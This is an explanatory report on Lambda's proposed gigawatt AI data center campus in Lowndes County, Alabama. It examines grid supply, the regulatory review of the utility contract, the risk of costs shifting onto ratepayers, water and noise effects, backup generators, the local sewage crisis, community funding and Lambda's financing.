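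Alabama Power's plants can generate more than 14,000 MW, according to Inside Climate News' *Alabama Power Gets Approval to Buy $622 Million Natural Gas Plant*. The utility needs most of its capacity above peak demand as a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather, so it cannot commit all of that capacity to Lambda.

Other data center developers are also seeking electricity from Alabama Power. By mid-2026 the utility had contracts for 4 GW of data center demand, about 3 GW of it added in a single quarter, according to the Energy and Policy Institute's *Alabama Power promises data center protections* (2026), citing Southern Company's statements to investors. It is unclear whether the 4 GW includes Project Red Clay. If it doesn't, Lambda's first gigawatt would bring the total to 5 GW, more than a third of the utility's present generating capacity.

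### From a request to a connection

Connecting a large customer to the grid usually begins with a load study. Engineers add the customer to a computer model of the grid and test what happens if a line or power plant fails when demand is high. The results show which lines the utility must build or strengthen. The utility also needs a substation at the site, with transformers to lower the voltage from the transmission lines, and it needs enough generation to meet the new demand. A special contract then sets the price and the customer's obligations.

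| Step | Reported status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Request for power | Cloverleaf asked for 1,500 MW |
| Load study | No results reported |
| Substation and lines | A transmission line crosses the site, but no upgrades reported |
| Generation | No plant or purchase reported for this campus |
| Contract | No filing reported under Cloverleaf's or Lambda's name |
| PSC approval | Pending |

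Alabama Power filed three data center contracts with the PSC between June and August. The Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group critical of utilities, traced one to Meta and another to Nebius, an AI cloud company like Lambda. The third is with Woostor, LLC, whose owner is unknown. The owner probably isn't Lambda or Cloverleaf. Alabama Power filed that contract on August 14, so the PSC's 45-day review should have ended in late September, but Project Red Clay was still waiting for approval in November.

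Anyone can look for a new contract in Docket 33709, the Alabama Public Service Commission's proceeding on data center contracts. The page for the *Generic Proceeding to Establish a Process for Consideration of Contracts* links to the filings. The contract may be under an unfamiliar name, as Meta's is under Dotier, LLC. One name to search for is Sandstone Cliffs DevCo, Cloverleaf's subsidiary.

### Where the power could come from

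Alabama Power's most recent large purchase was Lindsay Hill, an 895 MW gas plant near Billingsley. The PSC unanimously approved the $622 million purchase in 2025, according to SEJ's *Alabama Power Gets OK to Buy $622 Million Natural Gas Plant*. The utility said it needed the power by 2029 because its demand forecast included two large data centers, according to Energy Central's *Alabama Power Gets Approval to Buy $622 Million Natural Gas Plant*. The clean energy group Energy Alabama and the Greater-Birmingham Alliance to Stop Pollution argued that the company had not proved the need or properly considered solar power and batteries.

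Much of Lindsay Hill's output is therefore probably meant for other data centers. Even if all of it went to Project Red Clay, it would not quite supply a gigawatt.

The utility is also adding solar power for Meta's Montgomery data center. A Meta subsidiary is financing the solar part of Clearview Ranch, a 200 MW solar and battery project, and will buy all its output for 20 years, according to Alabama Daily News' *PSC approves construction of Macon and Bullock County solar facility*. Two other solar farms, Stockton I and II, total 260 MW. *Building Alabama* (Knowles, 2026) presented the Stockton deal as a model because the customer creating the demand helps pay for the new generation.

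Lambda could make a similar deal, but it would have to be much larger. Solar farms produce about a quarter of their capacity on average, so the three projects together would supply roughly 115 MW. A 1 GW campus would use about 800 MW on average and would also need power at night.

A new gas plant could run at any hour, but would be hard to finish by late 2028, when Lambda hopes to open its first facilities. Manufacturers have long waiting lists for large turbines, and a plant ordered now could easily take five years or more. Alabama Power would probably have to serve the first building from existing plants or purchased power. This is plausible because 250 MW is less than 2% of the utility's generating capacity. The later buildings are much more likely to need new plants.

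Alabama Power can borrow cheaply from the federal government for this expansion. Axios' *Data center demand gut-check* (2026) reported a $26.5 billion federal loan to Alabama Power and its sister company Georgia Power for generation and transmission. A federal official said the loan should save customers in the two states $7 billion. The savings depend on lower interest, and the utilities must repay the loan even if data centers buy less power than the utilities expect. When it announced the loan, Southern Company (2026) warned investors that growth in data center demand could create "capital access and revenue recovery risks".

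### What the regulator must decide

Alabama Legislature's *SB270* (2026), a state law in force since October 1, 2026, sets the standard for data center contracts of 150 MW or more. A contract is in the public interest if the PSC expects the data center to pay the added cost of serving it and expects the contract to benefit the utility's other customers. The added cost includes generation, transmission, fuel and taxes. Each of the four planned buildings would be large enough on its own to come under the law.

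The standard has two weaknesses. It relies on what the PSC expects when it reviews the contract, and the law does not require a later check of whether the customer covered its costs. The PSC can also count local economic growth as a benefit, so Lambda's forecasts of jobs and tax revenue could help its contract pass, even though those jobs and that revenue would not lower a household's power bill in another county.

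Energy Alabama supported the law, but its director, Daniel Tait, said regulators could "just say they considered those things and then do whatever they want", according to *Proposed Data Centers Could Use More Electricity Than All Alabama Homes Combined*, from Inside Climate News. He said courts usually defer to regulators, though a decision might be vulnerable if the PSC made no attempt to weigh the required factors.

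In July the PSC extended its review of data center agreements from 10 days to 45, according to Alabama Power's *How are data center agreements reviewed*. PSC staff can ask questions, seek changes or recommend rejection. Under the process Alabama Power proposed in August, a contract takes effect after 45 days unless the PSC disapproves it, so it can take effect without a vote by the commissioners.

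The state attorney general's office wants the Public Service Commission (PSC) to vote publicly on data center contracts (News From The States, 2026, *Alabama Attorney General's Office wants public PSC vote on data center contracts*). It also said the practice of approving contracts without a vote, in place since 1996, may have been illegal. Alabama Power says the practice is lawful. The PSC's October rules require more disclosure but still allow approval without a vote (Pillion, 2026, *Alabama Sets Stricter Data Center Rules. But There's a Loophole*).

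Jaclyn Brass of the Southern Environmental Law Center called the new process "better than what we had before" but said it doesn't do enough to keep other customers from paying for data centers, according to SEJ's *Alabama’s New Data Center Rules Still Leave Customers in the Dark* (2026). Monika Gerhart, of a renewable energy trade group, said "the numbers that matter most are still secret."

In the public copy of Nebius's contract for a 300 MW data center in Birmingham, Alabama Power blacked out the price, the contract length, the minimum bill, the required financial security and the names of both companies' signatories. The utility says that publishing these terms would weaken its position in later negotiations, and that the PSC and the attorney general's office see the full contract. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the price secret, but utilities in other states publish their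 minimum bills and contract lengths.

The PSC that reviews Lambda's contract may also have different members. If Alabama Power files the contract in December, the 45 days will run into 2027. The PSC grows from three seats to seven that year, and Governor Kay Ivey has already named four new members (Pillion (2026), in *Alabama Governor Names Four New PSC Members*). Jim Zeigler, who campaigned against data centers, will also join the PSC after defeating a sitting commissioner in the Republican primary (Hedgepeth (2026), in *Alabama’s Self-Proclaimed ‘AI Watchman’ Unseats Incumbent Public Service Commissioner*).

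One opponent could not block the contract, because a majority would have to reject it. The next governor may have more influence, because he will appoint a state energy secretary who will take over much of the PSC's power to set its own agenda.

### How a data center can raise other people's bills

A utility builds power plants and lines before a new customer uses them, then recovers the cost through bills over decades. If the customer arrives late, uses less power than planned or leaves early, most of the cost remains. The utility's shareholders may absorb some of it, especially while rates are frozen, but the utility can ask the regulator for permission to charge its other customers for the rest.

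Suppose Alabama Power invests $2 billion to serve a 1 GW campus, roughly the new capital that Southern Company's chief financial officer told investors each gigawatt of data center capacity would require. Suppose also that interest, profit, depreciation and taxes come to 10% of the investment each year, or $200 million, for 30 years, and that Lambda pays $250 million a year if it uses the whole gigawatt and proportionally less if it uses less. These annual figures exclude fuel.

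The table compares a contract without protections to a 15-year contract under which Lambda must always pay for at least 80% of the capacity it reserved. The last two columns show the yearly effect on other customers.

| What happens | Without protections | With an 80% minimum bill for 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Lambda uses the full gigawatt | Gain of $50 million | Gain of $50 million |
| Lambda uses half | Loss of $75 million | No gain or loss |
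| The campus opens two years late | Loss of $200 million until it opens | No gain or loss |
| Lambda leaves after 10 years | Loss of $200 million from year 11 | No gain or loss until year 15, then a loss of $200 million |

If the data center does well, it covers its own costs and some of other customers' costs. If it fails, those customers could lose four times as much each year as they would have gained.

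A $200 million loss would probably add $5 to $11 a month to a household's bill. The lower figure comes from Alabama Power's planned $160 million rate cut, which the company says will save a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month more than $50 a year. The higher figure comes from the Lindsay Hill plant, a $622 million investment that Alabama Power expected to add $3.32 a month to bills. That charge may also include operating costs, most of which an idle plant would avoid.

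A minimum bill protects other customers only if the price is high enough. If Lambda's full price were $210 million instead of $250 million, an 80% minimum bill would be $168 million instead of $200 million, leaving other customers to cover the $32 million difference every year. Alabama Power told the PSC that a minimum percentage means little without the price. The Energy and Policy Institute pointed out that the company then redacted the price from all three contracts.

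A minimum bill covers a delay only if it begins on a fixed date, whether or not the campus is ready. The Birmingham contract's term starts at the "Commencement of Electric Service", and it is unclear from the public copy what happens if the customer is late.

Upfront payments reduce the amount at risk. If Lambda paid $500 million in cash for the substation and lines, Alabama Power would have $1.5 billion left to recover, and an idle campus would cost other customers $150 million a year instead of $200 million.

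An exit fee makes a customer that leaves early pay its remaining minimum bills all at once. In the example, Lambda would owe $1 billion if it left after year 10. But a company that closes a data center may be short of money, so the utility also needs collateral, such as a bank's promise to pay if the customer doesn't. Collateral matters much more for Lambda than for Meta, which could pay a billion-dollar fee from its own cash.

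A 15-year contract does not fully cover a plant that takes 30 years to pay off. In the example, about half of the $2 billion would still be unpaid when the contract ended. This would be a serious problem if demand for computing had collapsed across the state, but if demand had kept growing, Alabama Power could use the plant to serve other customers instead of building a new one.

Alabama Power says its contracts include minimum bills, upfront payments and collateral. In August it told the PSC that they last "more than a decade" and require payment for at least 80% of capacity. Neither number appears in the rate schedule it proposed. Indiana Michigan Power publishes a 12-year minimum term and an 80% minimum bill, and AEP Ohio requires large data centers to pay for at least 85% of their capacity for up to 12 years. Alabama Power's protections are similar if its description is accurate, which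 outsiders can't check.

### Lambda's promise and the White House pledge

Lambda has promised to use "upfront financial commitments" to pay for all the power and grid infrastructure "required to serve the facility", Gallagher reported. The promise is easiest to believe for the substation and any lines that serve only the campus, because their cost is easy to identify and utilities often ask for the money before construction.

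The cost of a power plant is harder to assign because all customers share the plant. Alabama Power justified buying the Lindsay Hill plant by citing two data centers but planned to charge all its customers for it. The company could argue that the data centers' payments will offset that charge and that the plant makes the whole system more reliable. Even so, a data center can pay for everything a utility counts as "required to serve" it while households help pay for a plant the utility would not have bought without data centers.

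The word "commitments" is also ambiguous. It could mean cash, collateral, or a signed promise to pay minimum bills for years. At $2 billion per gigawatt, a cash payment would equal about 6% of Lambda's $33.1 billion estimate. That may be possible, but Lambda would need the money before the campus earned anything.

The promise covers infrastructure but doesn't mention fuel, which SB270 includes. Suppose Alabama Power spends $30 per megawatt-hour on fuel for its current sales and $45 on fuel for Lambda's additional power, because less efficient plants must run more often. If every customer paid the new average of about $32, Lambda would pay around $90 million a year less than its fuel cost, and other customers would pay the difference. To meet SB270's standard, the contract should make Lambda pay the difference instead.

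Lambda and Alabama Power have signed the White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge, Gallagher reported. The White House introduced the pledge in March 2026 with large technology companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Signers promise to pay for the new generating capacity and grid upgrades their data centers need, whether or not they use the power.

The pledge is voluntary, and an Alabama household could not normally sue over it. It leaves the hardest questions to each contract, such as how to divide the cost of a shared plant and who pays if fuel prices rise for everyone. Companies have mainly political reasons to keep the pledge, since breaking it would embarrass them and might make their next project harder to win. The PSC's review matters far more to customers because the PSC can reject a contract.

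Lambda's promise will therefore probably hold for equipment at the site, but this is much less certain for power plants. The best evidence would be a public contract showing the minimum bill, when it takes effect, the contract's length and the collateral required. An independent estimate of the cost of new plants would also help, because even a strict contract can shift costs to other customers if it assumes too low a figure.

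### The rate freeze and the rate cut

In December 2025 the PSC voted 3-0 to freeze Alabama Power's rates through 2027. PSC President Cynthia Lee Almond said there were no guarantees after that, according to WBHM's *Alabama regulators approve two-year electric rate freeze and two solar projects*. The freeze delayed the Lindsay Hill charge from 2027 to 2028. Alabama Power said it would absorb the plant's 2027 costs rather than collect them later.

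Energy Alabama called the freeze "a delay tactic" that would leave customers with the bill. Inside Climate News reported that average residential bills in Alabama Power's territory were already the highest in the nation, and that the company's profit in the second quarter of 2026 rose 15% from a year earlier, to $437 million.

On November 20, 2026, Alabama Power announced that it would cut rates by $160 million starting in January 2027, mainly because of revenue it attributed to large data centers. It also committed to keeping rates at or below the new level through 2028 (Everett 2026, *Data center revenue drove a $160 million rate cut for Alabama Power*). It is unclear whether this commitment covers the Lindsay Hill charge. A watchdog group instead credited the cut to a federal tax cut (Pillion 2026, *Alabama Power Announces $160 Million Rate Decrease for 2027 After Pushback*).

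Both explanations could be partly right. Data centers that pay on time help cover a utility's fixed costs. But the cut is weak evidence about Project Red Clay, because the campus would not open before late 2028. Alabama Power's commitment ends at almost the same time, so customers would see the campus's effect on their bills only after the company can raise rates again. In the example above, one idle gigawatt would cost other customers more each year than the cut saves them.

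### Using less power at peak times

Utilities build enough power plants to meet demand in the few hours a year when it is highest, which in Alabama are mostly cold winter mornings and hot summer afternoons. A data center that uses less power in those hours reduces the number of plants the utility needs.

OpenAI has promised that its 3.2 GW campus in Effingham County, Georgia, will reduce its power use during periods of high demand before residential customers are affected. The company will also pay an independent firm for an annual public audit of its commitments. It has not published how many megawatts it would cut or for how long, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

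Lambda's announcement, as Gallagher reported it, includes no promise to reduce electricity use at peak times and no independent audit. The companies behind both projects promise to pay the full cost of their infrastructure, and both would buy power from a Southern Company subsidiary. Alabama Power could therefore draw on its sister company's experience if it wanted a similar arrangement with Lambda.

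If Lambda agreed to cut its demand by 250 MW when asked, Alabama Power might avoid about $500 million of investment at the $2 billion per gigawatt rate. A 1 GW campus that made a cut of that size for 100 hours a year would lose only about 0.3% of its yearly computing.

Lambda may find this promise harder to make than OpenAI, which can decide which of its own work to pause. Lambda rents its computers to other companies, which may have paid for uninterrupted service, so it would need their agreement to pause their work. It could instead keep the computers running on backup generators, but the neighbors would be exposed to the noise and fumes.

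## Water, noise and promises to the neighbors

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, so a campus drawing a gigawatt has to remove about a gigawatt of heat around the clock. The cooling method Lambda chooses will determine most of its water use and much of the noise its neighbors hear.

### How closed-loop cooling works

Lambda has promised closed-loop cooling but hasn't settled its design. A typical system for AI chips works like this:

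1. Pumps push liquid through a metal plate on each chip, where the liquid absorbs heat.
2. The warm liquid flows to a heat exchanger and passes its heat through thin metal walls to a larger loop of water that serves the whole building. The two liquids never mix.
3. The larger loop carries the heat outdoors to coils that work like a car's radiator.
4. Fans blow outside air across the coils. If the air is too warm to cool the water enough, chillers (large refrigeration machines) do the rest.
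5. The cooled water flows back inside.

Evaporative cooling differs in the outdoor stage, where some of the water evaporates and carries heat away. *Project Jupiter Minimal Water Usage* (2025), a leaflet from the developer STACK Infrastructure about a campus in New Mexico, compares this to sweating. Each gallon that evaporates removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat. If Project Red Clay used 80% of a gigawatt on average, it would produce about 19 million kilowatt-hours of heat a day, and removing that heat by evaporation would consume roughly 7.5 million gallons of water.

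A "closed-loop" cooling system can still consume a lot of water if the indoor loop is connected to an evaporative cooling tower outdoors. Lambda's promise, as Gallagher reported it, doesn't clearly rule out such a tower. Cloverleaf's water request is better evidence that the site won't rely on evaporative cooling, because it asked for at most 100,000 gallons a day, little more than 1% of what full evaporative cooling would need.

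Saving water on site can take more electricity. If chillers had to remove the heat from 800 MW of computing on a hot afternoon, they might draw 200 MW, when Alabama's homes also need the most power. Lambda could avoid much of this demand with newer chips. Nvidia says its latest systems can run on water as warm as 113°F, which is hotter than almost any afternoon in Alabama, so fans alone could cool most of the equipment.

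Power plants use water too. A gas plant with cooling towers typically evaporates about 200 gallons for each megawatt-hour it generates. If such plants supplied the whole campus, they would use nearly 4 million gallons a day, though that water would come from rivers or wells elsewhere in the state.

### How much water the campus would use

Cloverleaf's representatives said publicly that they had requested up to 100,000 gallons of water a day from the Pintlala Water System, a small rural utility, Inside Climate News reported in June. Opponents often cite this figure, which is a maximum, not an average. A spokesperson also said the company hadn't finalized its expected water demand.

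An Alabama household uses about 300 gallons of water a day, judging by a utility's estimates in Inside Climate News' *Water Utility Says It Can’t Meet Demand for Alabama Data Center*. At that rate, 100,000 gallons would supply about 330 homes for a day, or roughly 9% of the households in Lowndes County.

The water request is large for a closed-loop system. Oracle (2026) expects each of the four data center buildings at Project Jupiter to need about 2.5 million gallons once, to fill the pipes, and then no more than 1,000 gallons a year. Kitchens and restrooms would use more than that. At 20 gallons per worker per day, Project Red Clay's approximately 300 permanent employees would need about 6,000 gallons a day, which leaves most of the request unexplained.

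Cloverleaf may have wanted enough water for the first fill. At 100,000 gallons a day, filling four systems like Oracle's would take 100 days, and daily use would then fall sharply. The request could also include construction water and a safety margin. The operator might also spray water on the outdoor coils on the hottest days, which would be less welcome to the neighbors because other customers use the most water then. Cloverleaf or Lambda could settle the question by publishing expected monthly use.

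The 1.2 GW campus that Starwood Digital Ventures has proposed in Delaware falls between these cases. According to WHYY's *How much water do data centers use?*, it could use up to 20 million gallons a year, an average of about 55,000 gallons a day.

It's unclear whether the Pintlala system can spare the water, because news coverage of the project doesn't give the system's capacity or its highest daily use. Residents can ask the utility for both figures. NRDC says the county lacks adequate surplus water capacity but doesn't cite a figure for the utility. In Bessemer, near Birmingham, a data center developer asked for 2 million gallons a day from a utility that could supply about 6 million, and the utility said it would need significant upgrades. Project Red Clay's request is a twentieth as large, which would be manageable for a system that can pump a million gallons a day but a serious problem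 for one that can pump 300,000.

Lambda has promised to pay for the power equipment it needs, but Gallagher's report mentions no similar promise for wells, pumps and water mains.

Reliable meters will also matter. In Georgia, Fayette County's *Facts about the QTS Fayetteville Data Center Campus Project* (2026) says that while the county was installing new meters, it found some that it had not connected to its digital system for billing and tracking water use. Officials were responding to public confusion about how much water the data center company QTS could use. A small utility with one very large customer would do well to publish that customer's readings.

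### Returning water through farm irrigation

Lambda plans to work with N-Drip, which makes gravity-powered drip irrigation, to help local farmers save water. The goal is to return at least as much water as the campus uses. Drip irrigation releases water slowly beside each plant's roots, so less runs off or evaporates than when a farmer floods a field.

The amount needed is small by farming standards. If the campus used 100,000 gallons every day, it would use 36.5 million gallons a year. A project that saved a foot of water per acre would need 112 acres to save that much. But Alabama gets plenty of rain, and most of its cropland has no irrigation. Where farmers irrigate only to supplement the rain, the saving might be closer to three inches, and Lambda would need about 450 acres.

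Gallagher's report doesn't explain how Lambda would measure the water savings. A sound method would meter the same fields before and after the change and adjust for rainfall, since farmers irrigate less in wet years. It would also subtract water that used to soak into the ground or drain back to a stream, because that water was never lost. Installing drip lines on land that had no irrigation would increase water use, even if the crops grew better.

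The water saved would probably not come from the Pintlala system. Farmers usually irrigate from their own wells, ponds or streams, so using less would not directly add to the utility's supply, though it could help if the farms and the utility drew on the same aquifer. Amazon India and the irrigation company Netafim have started similar projects around Bengaluru and Hyderabad, according to Far Eastern Agriculture's *Saving water with drip irrigation projects*. Such programs can help farmers, but they don't guarantee enough water for a data center's neighbors.

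### The standards in the development agreement

Cloverleaf says the development agreement sets legally binding standards on five subjects. News coverage of the agreement includes none of the numerical limits, and it doesn't mention who would check them or what Lambda would pay for breaking them.

| Subject | What the companies have said publicly | What a useful standard would contain |
|---|---|---|
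| Setbacks | Setbacks and buffers, with sight-line modeling | A minimum distance from homes for buildings, fans and generators |
| Noise | Noise-reduction measures | Day and night limits at the property line, including low-pitched sound |
| Lighting | DarkSky-compliant lighting | Shielded, downward-facing lamps and a limit on brightness |
| Water | Closed-loop cooling | Daily and yearly caps, with published meter readings |
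| Backup generators | Standards for their operation | A cap on hours and fixed times for testing |

The agreement may well contain such limits, and their exact wording matters more than which subjects it covers. A promise to take "reasonable measures" to reduce noise would be harder to enforce than a limit of 50 decibels at the property line, which a sound meter can check.

Linn Valley, Kansas, has drafted an ordinance that would keep data centers at least 500 feet from any home, or 1,000 feet for large facilities. An ordinance proposed in New Castle County, Delaware, would also require 1,000 feet from residential areas, according to WHYY's *Delaware data center proposal continues to face public opposition*. Lambda has room for a 1,000-foot setback. If the site were an 800-acre square, a buffer that wide on every side would still leave about 350 acres, five times the area of the four data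 center buildings.

Even if the agreement survives the lawsuits, the county would need money for inspections. In any new negotiation, the commission could ask Lambda to pay for an independent audit like the one OpenAI has promised in Georgia.

### What the neighbors would hear

The steadiest noise would come from the cooling fans, which run day and night. Closed-loop cooling can add to the noise, because a system that evaporates no water has to move much more air. People who live near data centers often complain of a low hum. Ordinary decibel readings give little weight to low-pitched sound, so the hum can keep people awake even when a site meets its noise limit.

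Adrian Johnson told Yellowhammer News in April that his back fence was about 900 yards from the site. In October, Everett described his property as bordering the site, perhaps because the site had grown. The distance matters because, in open air, the noise from a single machine drops by about six decibels each time the distance doubles.

If the campus has 430 generators and each produces 70 decibels at 23 feet, one generator would be about 29 decibels at 900 yards, which most people wouldn't notice outdoors. All 430 running together would be about 55 decibels at that distance, roughly the level of a quiet conversation. Trees and soft ground would lower both figures, while homes closer to the machines would get more noise. The same calculation applies to the fans, which run continuously.

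Good measurements around operating data centers are scarce. In 2024, Virginia's legislative audit commission reviewed the state's data centers, the largest cluster in the world. It found that most used no more water than a large office building, that the centers' generators contributed less than 4% of northern Virginia's nitrogen oxide emissions, and that constant noise was a problem for some people nearby. These findings suggest that the danger to a whole region is modest, but an average for northern Virginia doesn't measure the effects on someone living beside a gigawatt campus.

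Residents can cheaply record sound levels at their homes before construction starts. Without these readings, it will be hard to prove later how much noise the campus added.

### Backup generators

The example's figure of 430 generators is scaled from the Delaware proposal, which includes 516 diesel generators and tanks for 2.5 million gallons of fuel. At the same ratio of generators to power, Project Red Clay would need about 430 for a gigawatt or 645 for 1.5 GW. Lambda could install fewer if it uses batteries or if some customers accept interruptions.

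Diesel exhaust contains fine particles, which can damage the heart and lungs, and nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Data center generators lack the tall smokestacks that carry a power plant's exhaust away from the ground, so running them can worsen local air quality, according to Sierra Club's *Data Centers & DE*. The group, which campaigns against pollution, says operators test generators monthly and that people near some data centers report that generators run constantly. Starwood told Delaware regulators in its *Status decision application* that it would run generators only during outages, maintenance and testing.

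If Lambda routinely tested 430 generators one at a time, each for half an hour a month, a generator would be running for about ten hours every weekday. Testing several at once would take fewer hours but be louder.

Lambda would need an air permit from the Alabama Department of Environmental Management before installing the generators. Federal rules allow emergency engines to run up to 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance, with no limit during emergencies. A gigawatt of standard diesel generators at full power emits about 6.6 tons of nitrogen oxides an hour, so 20 hours a year would produce about 130 tons. If emissions reached 250 tons a year, which would take about 38 hours, the campus would probably count as a major new source of pollution and need a stricter review. Companies usually avoid that review by accepting an enforceable cap on their hours or emissions.

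The permit application should therefore show how many hours Lambda expects to run the generators and what type they are. The cleanest diesel models emit about 90% less nitrogen oxide than standard emergency ones, so choosing them would probably do more for the neighbors' air than any promise about testing times.

### The county's sewage problem

Much of the opposition to the campus's water use comes from the lack of working sewage systems. A conventional septic system collects a home's waste in an underground tank and lets the liquid seep into the soil. Much of the Black Belt has dense clay that drains poorly, so the liquid can rise to the surface or back up into the house. Systems designed for this soil cost far more, and some families who can't afford one run a pipe from the house to a ditch or the yard.

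Philip Alston, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty, visited in 2017 and wrote of houses "surrounded by cesspools of sewage". He said the state health department didn't know how many homes were affected and had no plan to find out. In 2023, after a civil rights investigation, the Biden administration reached an agreement with the department to measure the problem and improve conditions. The Trump administration ended the agreement in 2025, calling it "illegal DEI".

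The campus wouldn't cause this problem, and closed-loop cooling should produce little wastewater day to day. But NRDC warns that industrial wastewater would strain local infrastructure, and Lambda will have to dispose of its workers' sewage and any treated coolant it drains during maintenance. The clay makes disposal harder for a company too. In August, residents asked the county commission for the project's wastewater plans. The state would have to review those plans if Lambda wanted to discharge into a stream.

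### The community fund and the septic grant

Cloverleaf and Lambda are paying the community the pledged $10 million through the Central Alabama Community Foundation. Cloverleaf said in October that it had invested the first $1 million for 2026. Local fire departments and nonprofits such as Hope Inspired Ministries had already received more than $150,000 of it, Everett reported. The other $9 million depends on project milestones, so residents will see most of the money only if the campus goes ahead.

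On November 23, Project Red Clay announced its $500,000 septic grant to the Lowndes County Unincorporated Wastewater Program, which installs systems for low-income homeowners and has a waiting list. Blevins reported that the announcement included no start date for the work and no plan for the other $500,000 of the wastewater commitment. It is unclear whether the $1 million for wastewater is part of the $10 million or in addition to it.

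The grant will help some families a great deal, but it is small compared with the need. If a system suited to the local soil costs $25,000 and 40% of the county's roughly 3,700 households need one, the county would need about 1,500 systems, at a cost of $38 million. The 40% figure is near the low end of common estimates.

| Money available | Systems at $25,000 each | Share of the need |
|---|---|---|
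| $500,000 grant | 20 | 1.3% |
| $1 million wastewater commitment | 40 | 2.7% |
| $10 million community fund, if all spent on septic systems | 400 | 27% |

Lambda could pay the whole $38 million with a sum equal to about 0.1% of its estimated investment. The county could also pay it with less than a year of the tax revenue that Cloverleaf forecasts for local government, excluding schools, if the campus is built in full.

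OpenAI has promised $80 million in community benefits for its 3.2 GW campus in Georgia, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026). That is $25 million per gigawatt, compared with $10 million per gigawatt for the Lowndes County fund, although Lowndes County has greater needs.

Lambda says it could also help with wastewater and with weatherization, which makes homes cheaper to heat and cool. It plans to discuss both with residents and officials in the coming months, but it hasn't given an amount or a date for either.

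Perman Hardy, who grew up in the county, asked at the June open house how anyone could bring in a data center "when we still have people who have sewage in their yard". The online petition *Reject Project Red Clay on Alabama's Sacred Civil Rights Ground* calls on the state to fix the sanitation crisis before it approves any large project that relies on the same water and power systems. Thomas Ellis of the economic development commission disagrees with that order because he expects the project to pay for better services. He has a point that the money would be hard to find elsewhere, since the federal government has withdrawn and the county is poor.

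That argument requires residents to trust the companies, and many don't. Chequita Surles-Johnson and her husband run a diner on Highway 80 close to the site, so more than 1,000 construction workers could be good for their business. She opposes the campus anyway, partly because she fears pollution from the generators. When asked about Cloverleaf's promises to improve the community, she said, "We call them 'lies.'" John Urquhart, who read the August petition to the commission, told Alabama Reflector that he wasn't against new technology. He said that he and his family had put their life savings into the land, and that residents had been asking for answers since April.

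## How Lambda could pay for it

Lambda expects revenue of more than $1.5 billion in 2026, according to *AI算力资本战再升级!英伟达系“新云”Lambda拟融资30亿美元 为算力版图与IPO装填“弹药* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The company estimates that the Alabama campus will cost about 22 times that, so nearly all the money would have to come from investors and lenders rather than from Lambda's earnings.

### The money Lambda has raised

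Lambda announced in November 2025 that it had sold more than $1.5 billion of shares to investors led by TWG Global, a holding company (Lambda, 2025). Its borrowing since then includes three separate debts of close to $1 billion each.

In May 2026 Lambda raised the limit on its credit facility, a standing arrangement to borrow, to $1 billion. The old limit was $275 million, Converge Digest reported. *Lambda $1 billion senior secured credit facility*, a notice from Lambda's law firm, Davis Polk, shows that the new facility includes a revolving line, which Lambda can draw on and repay as needed. Lambda may not have borrowed the full $1 billion.

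Two loans for chips followed in August. Lambda (2026) announced on August 27 that it had closed the first, a $926 million loan led by Morgan Stanley that Bloomberg had earlier reported at $917 million. The next day, Bloomberg reported that Lambda had also raised about $1 billion of private debt, arranged by JPMorgan, to buy chips that Microsoft will lease (as cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal*). Each loan relies on a different customer's payments.

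Lambda has also been trying to sell more shares. In August, Bloomberg reported that it was discussing raising up to $3 billion at a valuation of at least $12 billion, according to Dina's *Lambda is raising up to $3bn before an IPO* (2026). By October, the round had grown to $4 billion at a valuation of $14.5 billion, with the investment firms Blackstone and Coatue leading it, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力订单暴增至500亿美元！英伟达支持的Lambda拟融资40亿美元冲刺IPO* (2026). Both reports relied on unnamed sources. Both valuations are more than double the $5.9 billion Lambda was worth after its 2025 round. Lambda does not appear to have announced that the new round closed.

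| Source of money | Amount | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares sold in November 2025 | More than $1.5 billion | Completed |
| Credit facility, May 2026 | $1 billion | Agreed, possibly not all borrowed |
| Loan led by Morgan Stanley, August 2026 | $926 million | Closed |
| Private debt arranged by JPMorgan, August 2026 | About $1 billion | Reported as raised |
| New shares, reported in October 2026 | Up to $4 billion | No closing announced |

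These sums add up to about $8.4 billion, a quarter of the $33.1 billion estimate, but much of the money is not available for Alabama. The August loans pay for chips that Lambda has already promised to other customers. Lambda has also had a year to spend what it raised in 2025. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimated that Lambda lost about $175 million in the year to mid-2025. The $4 billion round, if it closes, is therefore the most likely source of Lambda's own money for the campus.

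An AI cloud company can borrow $33 billion. CoreWeave, the best-known one, had $35.6 billion of debt at the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). But CoreWeave's revenue in the second quarter was $2.6 billion, about seven times Lambda's.

### Borrowing against a customer's promise

AI cloud companies can build sites many times their own size because lenders look mainly at the customer. A typical deal works like this:

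1. A customer signs a contract to pay for computing for several years.
2. The AI cloud company sets up a separate company to buy and own the chips.
3. Lenders advance most of the price. If the borrower stops paying, they can take the chips and the income from the contract.
4. The customer's payments cover the running costs and repay the loan, and the AI cloud company keeps what is left.

The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) describes the same logic for data center buildings. Lenders base the size of the loan on the rent in the lease, and the tenant's financial strength limits the debt's credit rating.

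This explains how Lambda got an investment-grade rating for its $926 million loan despite its losses. The customer is itself rated investment grade. Lambda pays roughly 7.3% interest, three percentage points above SOFR, the benchmark rate for dollar loans. It must repay the whole loan by the end of 2030, on a schedule that follows the customer's payments and the useful life of the chips.

Suppose Lambda buys $1 billion of chips with $200 million of its own money and an $800 million loan at 7%, repaid in five yearly payments of $195 million. A customer pays $350 million a year for the computing. Power, staff and the use of the building cost $100 million a year, which leaves Lambda $55 million a year after the loan payment. Suppose also that the chips lose value at the same rate as the equipment in the earlier tax example.

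| End of year | Loan still owed | Resale value of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $661 million | $800 million |
| 2 | $512 million | $600 million |
| 3 | $353 million | $400 million |
| 4 | $182 million | $200 million |
| 5 | Nothing | $100 million |

If the customer stays for all five years, Lambda earns $275 million on its $200 million and still owns the chips. The lenders are safe too, since the chips are always worth slightly more than the loan.

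### If the customer does not renew

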